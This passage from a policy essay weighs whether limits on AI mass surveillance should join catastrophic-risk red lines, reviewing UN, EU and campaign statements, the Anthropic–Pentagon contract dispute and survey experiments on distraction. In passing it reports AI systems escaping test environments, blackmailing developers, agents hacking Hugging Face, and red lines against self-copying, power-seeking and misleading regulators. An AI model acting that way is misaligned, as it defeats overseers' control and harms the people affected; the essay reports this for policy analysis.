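| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Opposes arbitrary or unlawful surveillance in its preamble; parties must assess the need for a moratorium or ban | Yes, for parties that ratify | National security (optional) and national defence |
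| EU AI Act (2024) | Forbids live identification by police in public, with exceptions | Yes, in the EU except Denmark and, in part, Ireland | Military, defence and national security |

UNESCO's text has the broadest prohibition and the widest support, but no legal force. The EU's is the only text in the table that would let a judge order a police force to switch off its cameras, and it has the longest list of exceptions. This is probably because governments have little reason to bargain over exceptions to a text they can ignore.

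### What states have done since

Several governments that adopted UNESCO's text have expanded surveillance. Britain added fixed cameras in Croydon in 2025, paid for more vans in 2026 and planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street. Hungary passed its law on Pride marches in 2025, and France searched for rioters in 2026. British officials would deny that their system is mass surveillance, and French officials could say they were investigating particular crimes. That defence is harder to make for Hungary, whose law lets police identify people for joining a peaceful march. Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, which Türk gave as examples of digital repression, are also UNESCO members.

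This does not prove that the recommendation had no effect, since these governments might have gone further without it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that UNESCO has since produced tools to help governments assess whether they are ready to develop AI responsibly. They also say that OHCHR's 2021 report became a foundational resource for organisations that advocate red lines. But that is an effect on campaigners, and there is no well-known case of a state ending a surveillance programme because an international body asked it to.

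Italy comes closest to being an exception. In December 2021, less than three months after OHCHR's call, its parliament suspended the use of face recognition cameras in public places by public authorities and private companies. The moratorium was to last until Italy had a specific law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest, and parliament later extended it to the end of 2025. But an Italian member of parliament had proposed a moratorium that spring, before OHCHR's report, and the country's data protection authority had already objected to a live matching system that the police wanted. The moratorium also let police use the technology against crime if the data protection authority approved.

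Limits have also come from local government. In October 2026, the elected head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying cameras made by Flock, a company known for its number plate readers, Crow's Nest reported. In each of these places, someone with domestic legal power had to make the decision. A UN call can give such people arguments and allies, but it has little effect where nobody in power wants to use them.

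## The case for one list of red lines covering surveillance and catastrophic risk

Governments might be more willing to support limits on mass surveillance if they were part of a single international list of red lines. The list would also forbid the use of AI for nuclear launch decisions and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Privacy campaigners would gain allies who can reach heads of government and AI companies, and people who fear a catastrophe could work with organisations that have years of experience campaigning against particular technologies.

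### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the best-known attempt at such a list at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley as the organisers. All three work mainly on the safety and governance of advanced AI.

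More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, and the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the campaign group PauseAI. Some signatories come from the human rights field, including Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the head of Reporters Without Borders, and Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group. But Access Now, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which helped draft the 2021 letter calling for a biometric ban, are not listed.

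The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", among other dangers. Neither the call nor the press release mentions surveillance.

Mass surveillance appears only in the organisers' answers to frequently asked questions, as one of six examples of uses that could be forbidden. The organisers cite UNESCO's non-binding recommendation in support. They also give four examples of behaviours that could be forbidden. A ban on a use binds the people who run a system, while a ban on a behaviour requires developers to build systems that never do a certain thing, such as copying themselves without permission. The organisers say they don't endorse any specific red line and want scientists and diplomats to settle the list.

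*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, treats surveillance as both a use of AI to ban and a behaviour AI systems must refuse. The ban on use would make it illegal in public spaces. The rule on behaviour would require an AI agent asked to guard a house to refuse to track the neighbours, even if its owner ordered it to. That rule makes sense for a general-purpose assistant, which can refuse a request. It would do nothing about the imagined city's cameras, because face-matching software runs the same search whether the target is a kidnapper or a trade unionist.

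What happened after the launch is less encouraging for privacy campaigners. The organisers held six workshops in five countries, with officials from the EU, Britain, India, Singapore and elsewhere. They report that participants kept arriving at the same six risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
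- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Mass surveillance is missing from the list. An exclusive focus on dangerous capabilities can't explain the omission, because the list also includes autonomous weapons, which the organisers class as a use. The organisers treat the agreement as a sign of consensus, but one campaign convened all six meetings and probably attracted people who already shared its concerns. Participants left surveillance out even though that setting should have favoured its inclusion.

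### What governments had agreed by December 2026

When Türk addressed the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, The Next Web noted that the campaign's deadline was less than four months away and that no such agreement existed. Governments did not announce one in the next three months.

The organisers had hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, would produce a document defining the red lines. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used his opening speech to ask for safety tests, protection of children and respect for human rights. On policing, he said that "machines can inform, but humans must decide". Live face matching easily meets that standard, since in London an officer reviews every alert. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, five months after the deadline.

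On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). These measures concern how companies build powerful models, so they wouldn't affect how police use cameras. Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. He welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN but said the situation required practical solutions.

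This was at least close to one of the outcomes the Global Call's organisers had proposed for 2026, in which willing governments would open treaty negotiations with a joint statement. But two days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings between governments and AI experts, were still asking those governments to start negotiating.

Britain made the last proposal on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Surveillance is not on the list. Burnham's government had announced its law on police face recognition less than four weeks earlier, so it's hard to imagine Britain proposing a ban.

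### Türk and the AI safety groups in September 2026

Volker Türk's speech of 7 September moved the UN human rights office much closer to the catastrophic-risk campaigns. The Next Web pointed out that the EU's red lines all concern how people apply AI to other people. Türk's examples concern what a system can do, namely escape a test environment and blackmail developers. He didn't explain how such systems might endanger humanity, but his spokeswoman mentioned harm to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*).

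In the same speech, he also supported banning a specific use of AI, joining calls for an urgent prohibition of weapons that kill without human involvement, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). He could also have called for a ban on mass surveillance, which his office had described in June as one of the harms that AI makes possible, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The closest he came to the subject was saying that when the owners of AI companies talk about freedom, they mean little more than the "freedom to exploit our data" (Raja, *UN*, 2026).

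A week later Türk sent his open letter to states and developers. By then a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a public warning about extinction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow down so that safeguards could keep pace. Türk welcomed Amodei's proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues reported that he asked countries that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents and human rights due diligence, and to verify what the companies' models can do. He also wanted the United States and China to align their rules. Privacy was among the rights he considered under threat, but none of the requests Global Issues reported would limit surveillance.

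Türk also wrote that governments should judge AI primarily by its impact on human rights, and The New Indian Express quotes him asking for rules on frontier models "grounded in international human rights law". This gives both causes the same legal basis, because extinction would violate the right to life and scanning crowds may violate the right to privacy. But it doesn't put them on the same list of red lines, because human rights law allows proportionate limits on privacy. A lawyer can accept Türk's standard and still think that police should be allowed to scan a railway station for a murderer.

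AI Safety Connect issued its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with CeSIA and The Future Society on 24 September. The statement is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The three AI safety groups ask governments to limit it until it can be done safely. They list "systematic human rights violations" among the crises to prevent, but don't mention surveillance. Most of the 22 organisations that had signed by 28 September work on AI safety or governance, and only one, Youth for Privacy, has privacy in its name.

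### The call for a halt to frontier AI

The rights groups published their own statement five days after the AI safety groups. More than 60 organisations and experts signed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. The signatories say they work on digital rights, civil liberties, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender justice, racial justice, education and environmental justice. Campaigners against surveillance usually belong to the first two fields. AI safety is not on the list, so this was a human rights coalition that adopted the main demand of the catastrophic-risk campaigns, rather than an alliance of the two movements.

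According to the text that Media Rights Agenda published, they demanded that governments immediately halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI worldwide and open talks on a binding treaty. They also demanded that companies stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and that investors stop funding them and press the companies they own to comply.

The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

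- **Independent oversight and certification.** Outside assessors test each advanced model against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards before release. The model must have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms.
- **Transparency on safety.** Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, as well as serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
- **Due diligence.** Companies identify, prevent and address harm to people and the environment, and both the companies and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
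- **Prohibition of dangerous capabilities.** Governments forbid systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that outruns containment.
- **Controls in critical sectors.** Strict limits apply to AI in fields such as health and finance.

The statement's signatories describe surveillance as a harm, writing that AI is already "accelerating surveillance and weapons systems", along with fraud, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. Their demands to governments, companies and investors don't include a limit on surveillance, and neither do the first four conditions. The controls on critical sectors might cover some government uses of AI.

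Certification could also restrict some surveillance indirectly. If the internationally agreed human rights standards covered surveillance, an assessor could refuse to certify a frontier model that its maker intended to sell for reading a whole population's messages. The imagined city could still run its face-matching software throughout the moratorium, because that software doesn't need a frontier model.

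Rights groups have moved strikingly far toward warning about catastrophic risk. Fight for the Future, known for its campaigns against AI surveillance, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Then, on 30 September, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece with a title PauseAI could have used, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

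A limit on surveillance could be the basis for joint work between the two movements in three ways. One ban might serve both aims, each movement might endorse the other's demand on a shared list, or one movement might adopt the legal form of the other's demand.

### One ban for both aims

A ban on mass surveillance would directly reduce catastrophic risk if AI surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent. Like extinction, a permanent loss of freedom can't be undone. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this danger in his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat".

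The argument starts from how dictatorships end. Crowds become too large to arrest, soldiers or officials change sides, a ruler dies without an accepted successor, or a foreign power intervenes. Surveillance helps a regime against crowds and defectors, but it used to need an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and had even more informers, but it still couldn't follow everybody. That October, security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

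AI removes much of the need for staff. Suppose a country of 16 million people records everything its citizens write and say near a phone, averaging 10,000 words per person per day. A language model would have to process about 210 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. At ten cents per million tokens, about the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025, reading all of it would cost around $21,000 a day. Collecting and transcribing it would cost more. The secret police could then find everyone who suggested a demonstration before anyone had agreed to come. They could monitor their own officers in the same way, so an officer thinking of changing sides would be afraid to sound out a colleague.

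This makes it plausible that AI could help a dictatorship last much longer. Saying it could make one permanent is a stronger claim, since surveillance doesn't stop a ruler from dying, settle who comes next, or defeat a foreign army. North Korea has kept one family in power since 1948 mostly without AI, while the Soviet Union fell apart largely because of reforms that its own leader began. To last forever, a regime would also need a reliable succession and no strong rivals abroad, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that combination is.

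The argument also supports a broader ban than most privacy campaigners have asked for, covering mass surveillance in general, including the automated analysis of communications. A ban on live face matching would leave the more dangerous part of the system alone, because cameras can show who came to a march, but finding out who is planning one takes access to messages. A moratorium on frontier AI wouldn't stop this either, because cheap existing models can already read the messages. A general ban would address both surveillance and catastrophic risk, but it would be the hardest to define and would meet the strongest opposition from intelligence agencies.

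A ban would do the most good in democracies, which are also the countries most likely to adopt it. OHCHR warned in 2022 that a change of government can turn a surveillance system to a different purpose. A would-be dictator who inherits a finished system can use it on the first day. Building one would take months or years, during which courts, journalists and crowds could still resist. A ban would do much less for people who already live under a dictatorship, because their rulers would be unlikely to obey it.

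None of the 2025 and 2026 statements makes this argument, although several contain parts of it. The article on the OECD website says red lines should protect the "survival, security, and liberty of humankind". Türk warned of "irreversible change" in his letter and objected in his speech that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, though he wasn't talking about police states.

The omission matters because the Global Call's organisers say red lines are meant primarily to prevent the most severe and potentially irreversible harms. Live face matching in one city is serious, but the next council can switch it off, so it looks out of place on a list with engineered pandemics. The permanent-dictatorship argument explains why mass surveillance might belong there, and anyone who wants to keep it on the list will probably have to make that argument openly.

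### Backing each other's demands

The two movements could cooperate without agreeing on any theory. Privacy groups would endorse limits on frontier AI, and AI safety groups would endorse a ban on mass surveillance, much as legislators support each other's bills.

So far, the support has mostly gone from rights groups to AI safety groups. The rights groups adopted the demand to halt frontier AI on 29 September, while the AI safety groups had asked for nothing on surveillance five days earlier. AI Safety Connect and its partners said their list of priorities was not exhaustive, so they could easily add surveillance to it. But the rights groups asked for nothing in return for their support, which leaves them with little to bargain with. They see frontier AI as a cause of harms they already fight, such as fraud, job losses and the concentration of wealth, so they might answer that they weren't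 bargaining.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) looks more like a shared platform. It lists about 40 organisations as endorsers, including trade unions, religious groups, the democracy organisations Common Cause and Protect Democracy, and the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign on catastrophic risk. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* carries part of the text. The signatories would prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is both strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They also consider civil liberties and privacy to be at risk, and one part of the declaration is about avoiding the concentration of power.

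The declaration shows that such a coalition is possible, but Access Now, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch are again missing from the organisations shown. It also calls for a specific prohibition on superintelligence but expresses only a general concern for privacy, which a government could endorse while keeping its surveillance cameras.

Pielemeier found a similar separation in the four open letters he compared. One had 84 signatories, mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from outside Europe and North America, while 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed another. The organisers worked independently at about the same time, and relatively few people signed more than one letter. He saw "a critical lack of stakeholder coordination". Yet all four letters supported independent oversight of AI. The two movements may find it easier to support each other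 on who inspects AI companies and government users than on which uses to ban.

Governments are the bigger obstacle. The Global Call's organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they represent the "lowest common denominator" among states. This is persuasive for engineered pandemics, which every government fears, but not for mass surveillance, which many governments practise and few see as a threat when they do it themselves. UNESCO's members could all reject mass surveillance in 2021 because doing so had no consequences for them. An enforceable prohibition would give the United States, China, Britain and France a reason to stay out of the whole agreement, and people who fear extinction could reasonably decide that including surveillance isn't worth that risk.

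Negotiators could reduce that drawback with a framework convention, one of the forms suggested in the OECD website's article. States would join a general treaty and then choose among separate protocols. The 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons works this way, and a state must accept at least two of its protocols to join. A government could accept the protocols on nuclear launch decisions and self-replicating AI and refuse the one on surveillance. Opposition to the surveillance protocol couldn't block the rest of the treaty, but mostly the same states would refuse it as would refuse a separate surveillance treaty. Privacy groups would gain a place in the negotiations and a text for other states to join, which is useful but far less than the shared list seems to offer.

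### Borrowing the legal form

In their September 2026 statement, the rights groups demanded a halt until safeguards are in place, as OHCHR did in 2021.

| | OHCHR, 2021 | Rights groups, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Sale and use of high-risk AI; use of remote biometric recognition in public | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI |
| Who has to act | States | Governments, companies and investors |
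| What ends the halt | "Adequate safeguards" for high-risk AI; eight conditions for biometric recognition | Five conditions |
| Who decides | Not stated | Independent assessors certify each model; no body named to end the halt |
| What stays forbidden | AI that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law | Systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control |

The newer version corrects two weaknesses of the older one. It applies to sellers and their investors as well as to states, and it requires outside certification before release, whereas OHCHR did not specify who would check the evidence. It also stops development, which matters for frontier AI. A face-matching program harms nobody until someone connects it to cameras, but a dangerous model could do harm inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident suggests.

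OHCHR didn't define "high-risk" AI, and the rights groups define frontier AI partly by its potential for severe or widespread harm, so a regulator would have to decide how dangerous a model is before knowing whether to halt it. The assessors would certify individual models, but somebody would still have to decide whether transparency rules in dozens of countries were good enough to end the moratorium. Governments would also have to permanently ban uncontrollable systems before the temporary halt could end, so a company whose main project was self-improving AI might never be allowed to resume it.

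Both versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The article on the OECD website applies the same reasoning to forbidden behaviours. Once regulators have defined a red line precisely, developers must show before release that their system won't cross it. The article concedes that developers of current language models probably can't show this. A halt with that condition would last until someone invented a better kind of AI or a better way of testing it.

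It's unclear whether anyone borrowed the conditional form from the UN. The AI safety groups' statement on self-improvement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration also use "until", and diplomats used conditional moratoriums long before either movement existed. The human rights coalition had a precedent from its own field, but the signatories didn't cite it.

Of the three kinds of cooperation, this one fits the documents best. It also commits the two movements to the least, because neither has to support the other's ban. A lawyer who drafted conditions for face recognition could help draft conditions for frontier models, and the movements could agree on what counts as an independent assessor.

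### When a developer sets the limit

The most direct test of a surveillance limit on frontier AI came from a contract rather than a treaty. According to the Global Call's organisers, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove two restrictions from a $200 million Pentagon contract, one on mass domestic surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits.

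The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

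The Pentagon dispute gives some support to a shared list, because a company that worries about catastrophic risk treated surveillance and autonomous weapons as limits of the same kind, and employees of its competitors agreed. The dispute also shows that governments care about access to frontier models for sensitive work, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. The government may simply have objected to a supplier deciding what the government could do.

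The clause was a narrow limit on surveillance. It protected only Americans, whereas article 17 of the Covenant protects people regardless of nationality. It also applied to only one company's models, so the Pentagon could turn to a competitor with looser terms. A treaty could fix both problems.

The appeals court's reasoning raises a further difficulty for the Global Call. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Forbidding a behaviour depends on that ability, because the developer has to build a model that refuses surveillance even when a customer orders it. Under this ruling, an American company that builds such a model on its own initiative might lose government work. If the United States had accepted the same limit in law, the company could reply that it was obeying a rule that also bound the government.

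## The case for keeping rights and catastrophic-risk campaigns separate

A shared list of red lines would require each movement to use some of its influence for the other's aim, and both have reasons to refuse. Since 2023, rights groups have complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Catastrophic-risk campaigners have reason to fear that a red line on surveillance would drive away the governments whose consent they need most.

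### The objections of 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, mainly to discuss frontier models. Just before it opened, Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, warned against a summit "led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" to the detriment of the people AI was hurting most. She thought the agenda clearly favoured the technology industry.

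Her evidence came from welfare fraud detection. In an earlier trial, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly investigated disabled people for fraud, and the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to detect fraudulent child benefit claims. A week before his government hosted the summit on future dangers, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promoted AI as a way to catch benefit cheats, despite the record of harm from this use.

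Civil society groups that attended the summit were more conciliatory. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, they asked governments to regulate the "full range of risks", starting with harms already supported by a decade of evidence. Their examples included biometric systems in migration, security and schools. They argued that enforcing existing laws and giving regulators real powers would also prepare society for later dangers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed alongside the Algorithmic Justice League, so this version of the objection did not prevent them from working together. Satija's version is harder to reconcile with a joint campaign because she objected to the subject itself.

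The attendees also objected to who was included, saying that treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk would further concentrate power and produce rules unfit for their purpose. This objection would hold even if talk of extinction drew no attention away from other issues.

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues instead that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't answer Satija's question about what such research would displace.

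### Which groups have moved

Amnesty International's demands have become more drastic since 2023, but its reasons have changed much less. *Violations in the Shell* (2026), an Amnesty report, calls for a ban on chatbots, image generators and other standalone generative AI built by unlawfully scraping the web. The models it examines include those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, so the ban could stop many of the same products as a moratorium on frontier AI. Amnesty's grounds are mass invasion of privacy, discrimination, and threats to freedom of expression and thought.

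The difference in grounds would matter in practice. Amnesty's test would allow a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed data but prohibit a harmless image generator trained on scraped photographs. In June, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and states to halt the supply of AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Here too, the signatories appealed to accountability and humanitarian law. Amnesty can evidently seek some of the same restrictions as catastrophic-risk campaigners without sharing their fear of catastrophe.

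It is unclear whether AI Now has changed its view. Türk, the coalition that asked on 29 September for a halt to frontier AI, and Fight for the Future have shifted most clearly.

Domino and Weedon (2026) restate the 2023 objection in a stronger form in *Who Is AI Risk For?* Two weeks of warnings from AI company leaders prompted them to ask what AI is doing to people's rights now. They argue that risk isn't an objective property of a model, because people choose which harms to name and measure. In their view, when experts treat risk as a technical problem, technical fixes take priority over accountability and remedies for victims. They count red lines among the technical tools that have this effect.

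If they are right, adding surveillance to a list of red lines wouldn't satisfy rights campaigners. A red line could forbid police to put strike organisers on a watchlist, but organisers who were listed anyway would need a way to find out, sue and receive compensation, which lists of red lines usually don't provide.

### The terms on which rights groups cooperate

Fight for the Future published its statement on 14 September 2026, after the heads of frontier companies had called for a pause. Its director, Evan Greer, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", but said the people building it should not write the rules. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected, and to hold companies responsible for harm they had already done.

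Greer also set the condition that new laws must not undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies. Some catastrophic-risk campaigners will find this hard to accept. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Digital rights groups see this as a way to keep a few companies from controlling the technology, but it is a serious problem for people who fear a model that helps someone make weapons, because nobody can recall published weights. A law could exempt less capable open models, but the two sides would still disagree about the most capable ones.

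Two days before that statement, Fight for the Future had publicised a demand by online creators that the American hardware chains Lowe's and Home Depot drop mass surveillance. Greer doesn't mention that campaign or ask for a limit on surveillance in the statement on AI danger. So even an organisation that takes both problems seriously was campaigning on them separately.

The October letter from the Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance project (MAP-AI) sets out the terms in more detail. According to MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, the signatories welcome the new attention to AI risk, including the concerns of company leaders and employees. But they insist that these concerns should "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to the harms that researchers and civil society have documented for years, including enhanced surveillance. MAP-AI is a joint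 project of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, so Pielemeier, the Initiative's director, is an interested party when he compares this letter with three others.

The signatories' two other terms are that governments should not use urgency as an excuse to shut people out of lawmaking, and that they should build several connected initiatives instead of one comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. The second term would rule out most versions of a joint list. It also conflicts with the rights groups' call three days earlier for a binding treaty on frontier AI, so rights groups disagree among themselves about what form an agreement should take.

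The campaigns also differ on whether to put inclusion ahead of speed. In the letter Pielemeier examined, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to help "buy time". A person who thinks dangerous systems are a year away will see an open consultation in dozens of countries as too slow. MAP-AI's signatories, who come mostly from outside Europe and North America, have more reason to worry about rules written in a hurry by a few governments and companies.

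In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, CCG and GNI (2026), the organisations behind MAP-AI, had already asked it to move beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological security. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* reports that a participant in its discussions complained of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people agree on goals such as transparency but not on which harms come first. The proposed solution was to work together on the harms that communities suffer now, without waiting for agreement on concepts. That is a sensible way to run a coalition, but it favours the rights side by putting current harms first.

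In Britain, rights groups have kept their AI campaign to human rights. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 17 November, complains to Burnham that his government missed a deadline to answer a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights. It asks for a law prohibiting AI that is incompatible with human rights, and none of its demands concerns systems that escape control. The letter reminds Burnham of his promise to be "clear-eyed" about AI's risks, but the risks it describes are to equality, privacy and the right to a remedy.

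### The argument for a short list

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, produced the best example of a short list. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the participants agreed in Beijing, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
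- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross any of the other lines

The list does not include surveillance. The second line comes closest, but it concerns an AI system that gathers power for itself, not one that runs a government's cameras on orders. The scientists didn't explain the omission. They may never have considered surveillance, since all five lines concern what AI systems do or make possible, not how governments use them.

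Leaving mass surveillance out of the scientists' five red lines probably helped their proposal in China. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". A sixth line against mass surveillance would probably not have had the same reception, given China's use of face recognition on Uighurs. But the evidence is thin, because the officials' enthusiasm committed them to nothing and nobody knows what they would have said about a longer list.

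The stronger version of the argument is that the two bans need different levels of participation. A ban on live face matching can work in a single country. If Portugal adopts it, police can't use live matching on a march in Lisbon, even if China still allows it. But a ban on self-copying AI works only if nearly every country able to build such a system accepts it, because a system that escapes in one country can do damage in all the others. The scientists recognised this when they proposed making access to global markets depend on meeting the agreed standards.

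Suppose that the ban on self-copying AI needs both the United States and China, and that each has an independent 50% chance of accepting a short list. The chance that both accept is then 25%. If adding a surveillance item lowered each government's chance to 30%, the chance that both accept would fall to 9%. These numbers are invented, and in reality each government's decision would depend heavily on the other's. But the example shows why making each government moderately more reluctant could greatly reduce the chance of an agreement that needs both.

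This reasoning should also interest privacy groups. A separate surveillance treaty could start with the countries that want one, so its supporters would not need to weaken it for the United States or China. With a joint list, they would have to negotiate with the governments least willing to accept a strong rule.

But a short list also has drawbacks. The scientists called theirs non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. Yet IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, asks developers to show that their systems won't cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". A first list easily becomes the standard reference, which makes later additions harder, so privacy campaigners who agree to wait for a second round may wait a long time.

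Some conflicts between the movements would remain even if they left out surveillance. The Beijing statement calls for registration of powerful models and for ways to stop dangerous ones from spreading, and such rules could violate Greer's condition on open models. Some privacy groups will also want to know how much monitoring the rules would require.

### Survey experiments on distraction

If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, rights groups should stay away from campaigns that spread it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

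In each experiment, participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

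The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards. A low adjusted p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
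| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
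| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Minus signs in the last seven rows would indicate distraction, and only one appears there. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and in the first study they also made people more worried about immediate harms. In the third study, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

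The one negative result deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. In the second study, extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third study didn't replicate this. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But the third study included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement, not just one from each category as in the second. Either change, or chance, could explain the discrepancy.

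*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss catastrophic risk, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate one danger higher without rating any other lower, but a parliamentary committee can't use the same meeting time for both runaway AI and police cameras, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both causes. *Nature*'s editors and Satija were complaining about governments and public debate, whereas the experiments measured how individuals answered a survey after reading five headlines.

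*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

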